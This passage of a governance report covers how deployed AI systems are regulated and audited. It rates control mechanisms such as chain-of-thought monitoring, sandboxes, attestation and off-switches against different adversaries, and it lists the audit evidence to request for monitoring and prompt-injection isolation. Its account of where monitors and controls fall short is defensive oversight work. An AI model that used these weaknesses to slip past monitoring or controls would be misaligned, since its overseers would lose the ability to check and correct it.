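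A similar test determines how long older systems stay exempt. A high-risk system on the market before the new start date does not have to meet the requirements until its design changes significantly. The provider can sell more copies of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies time to adapt, but it could discourage a provider from replacing an old model with a safer one, because the replacement might end the exemption.

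California's law requires developers to publish a new transparency report before they release a substantially modified frontier model.

OpenAI's framework includes a practice that other companies could copy. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. The email assistant's company could likewise decide at approval which changes will require new tests:

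- A different model, a compressed copy or a new tool would require the full set of tests and new thresholds for the monitors.
- A reworded system prompt might need only the tests for confidentiality and prompt injection.
- A routine update to the price list might need no new tests, because the company expected such updates when it approved the assistant.

### How ready the technology is

A regulator also needs to know whether a control is available before requiring it. In September 2026, Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, of which six concern monitoring, seven verification and seven enforcement. The underlying technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial production. Two more need integration or scaling up, two need further research and one is speculative.

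The highest rating means only that a major provider offers the technology. Ansari therefore separately examined how well each mechanism would work against four kinds of adversary: the developer, the deployer, the user and someone who retrains or extends the model. Each could have low, medium or high capability, which gives twelve cases. Ansari counts whoever serves the model as a deployer, so the email assistant's hosting firm is included.

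The table shows results for seven mechanisms related to this report's three controls. The second column shows how many of three vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) offer a relevant feature.

| Mechanism | Vendors | Readiness | Adequate | Partly adequate | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation in protected hardware | 1 | Near-term | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 0 | Needs research | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
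| Rules for agents' actions | 3 | In production | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool permissions and sandboxes | 3 | In production | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Output filtering | 3 | In production | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 3 | In production | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Off-switch | 2 | In production | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

How widely a control is available is a poor guide to how strong it is. All three vendors support chain-of-thought monitoring, but Ansari rates it inadequate in five of the twelve cases. Attestation is less widely available, but Ansari rates it inadequate in only one case.

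Ansari concludes that the high readiness ratings hold only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Someone who retrains the model can remove safeguards built into it, but controls outside the model, such as limits on access, can remain in place.

The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random, and agreed with the first rater on five. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, chain-of-thought monitoring and signed records of tool calls. Both are among the fifteen mechanisms counted as in production, and using the second rater's ratings for them would reduce that count to thirteen. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less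 than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only seven mechanisms.

Some ratings may also be out of date, because the vendor documents are from May 2026. Ansari put zero-knowledge proofs in a category that implies roughly five to ten more years of work, but Anthropic released FlashProve two months after the paper appeared. FlashProve has the limits described earlier, but the technology is advancing faster than the rating suggests.

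The ratings describe large commercial services, so they apply less directly to the email assistant, which uses an open-weight model hosted by another firm. The assistant's company should ask that firm which controls it provides.

### Evidence to request

A supplier's policy documents show what it intends to do. Records from the running system are better evidence, especially if the auditor chooses the dates and the sample. Based on the documents above, the table lists records an auditor could request for each control.

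| Control | Evidence to request | Basis | What it would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | The approved baseline, including the model, libraries and configuration | NIST's draft outline | That the hosting firm is running that baseline, or that it lists every part that matters |
| Identity verification | The record of changes, with the name of each reviewer | RAND, IE.MLCM-1 | That nobody made an unrecorded change |
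| Identity verification | A fresh attestation report from the server in use | Ansari | That the model is safe, or that nobody tampered with the hardware |
| Input isolation | A list of the tools and data that the assistant can reach | RAND, IE.ACA-2 and II.NSS-2 | That an injection cannot misuse a permitted tool |
| Input isolation | Results of injection tests on the company's own kinds of email | RAND, IE.IV-1 | That the system can resist an attacker who adapts |
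| Input isolation | The rules for the agent's actions, with examples of blocked and approved calls | Ansari | That the rules are correct, or that people read requests before approving them |
| Monitoring | The monitoring plan, with baselines and alarm thresholds | EU AI Act; Rao and colleagues | That the monitor detects rare or hidden harm |
| Monitoring | Complete logs for dates the auditor chooses | EU AI Act; NIST's draft outline | What happened in any part of the system that does not write to the log |
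| Monitoring | Incident files, including the cause, the repair and any report to an authority | OpenAI's framework; SB 53 | How many incidents nobody noticed |
| All three | The date and results of the latest assessment, matched to the record of changes | NIST's draft outline; RAND, II.SAVM-1 | How the system behaves in situations that the assessment did not cover |
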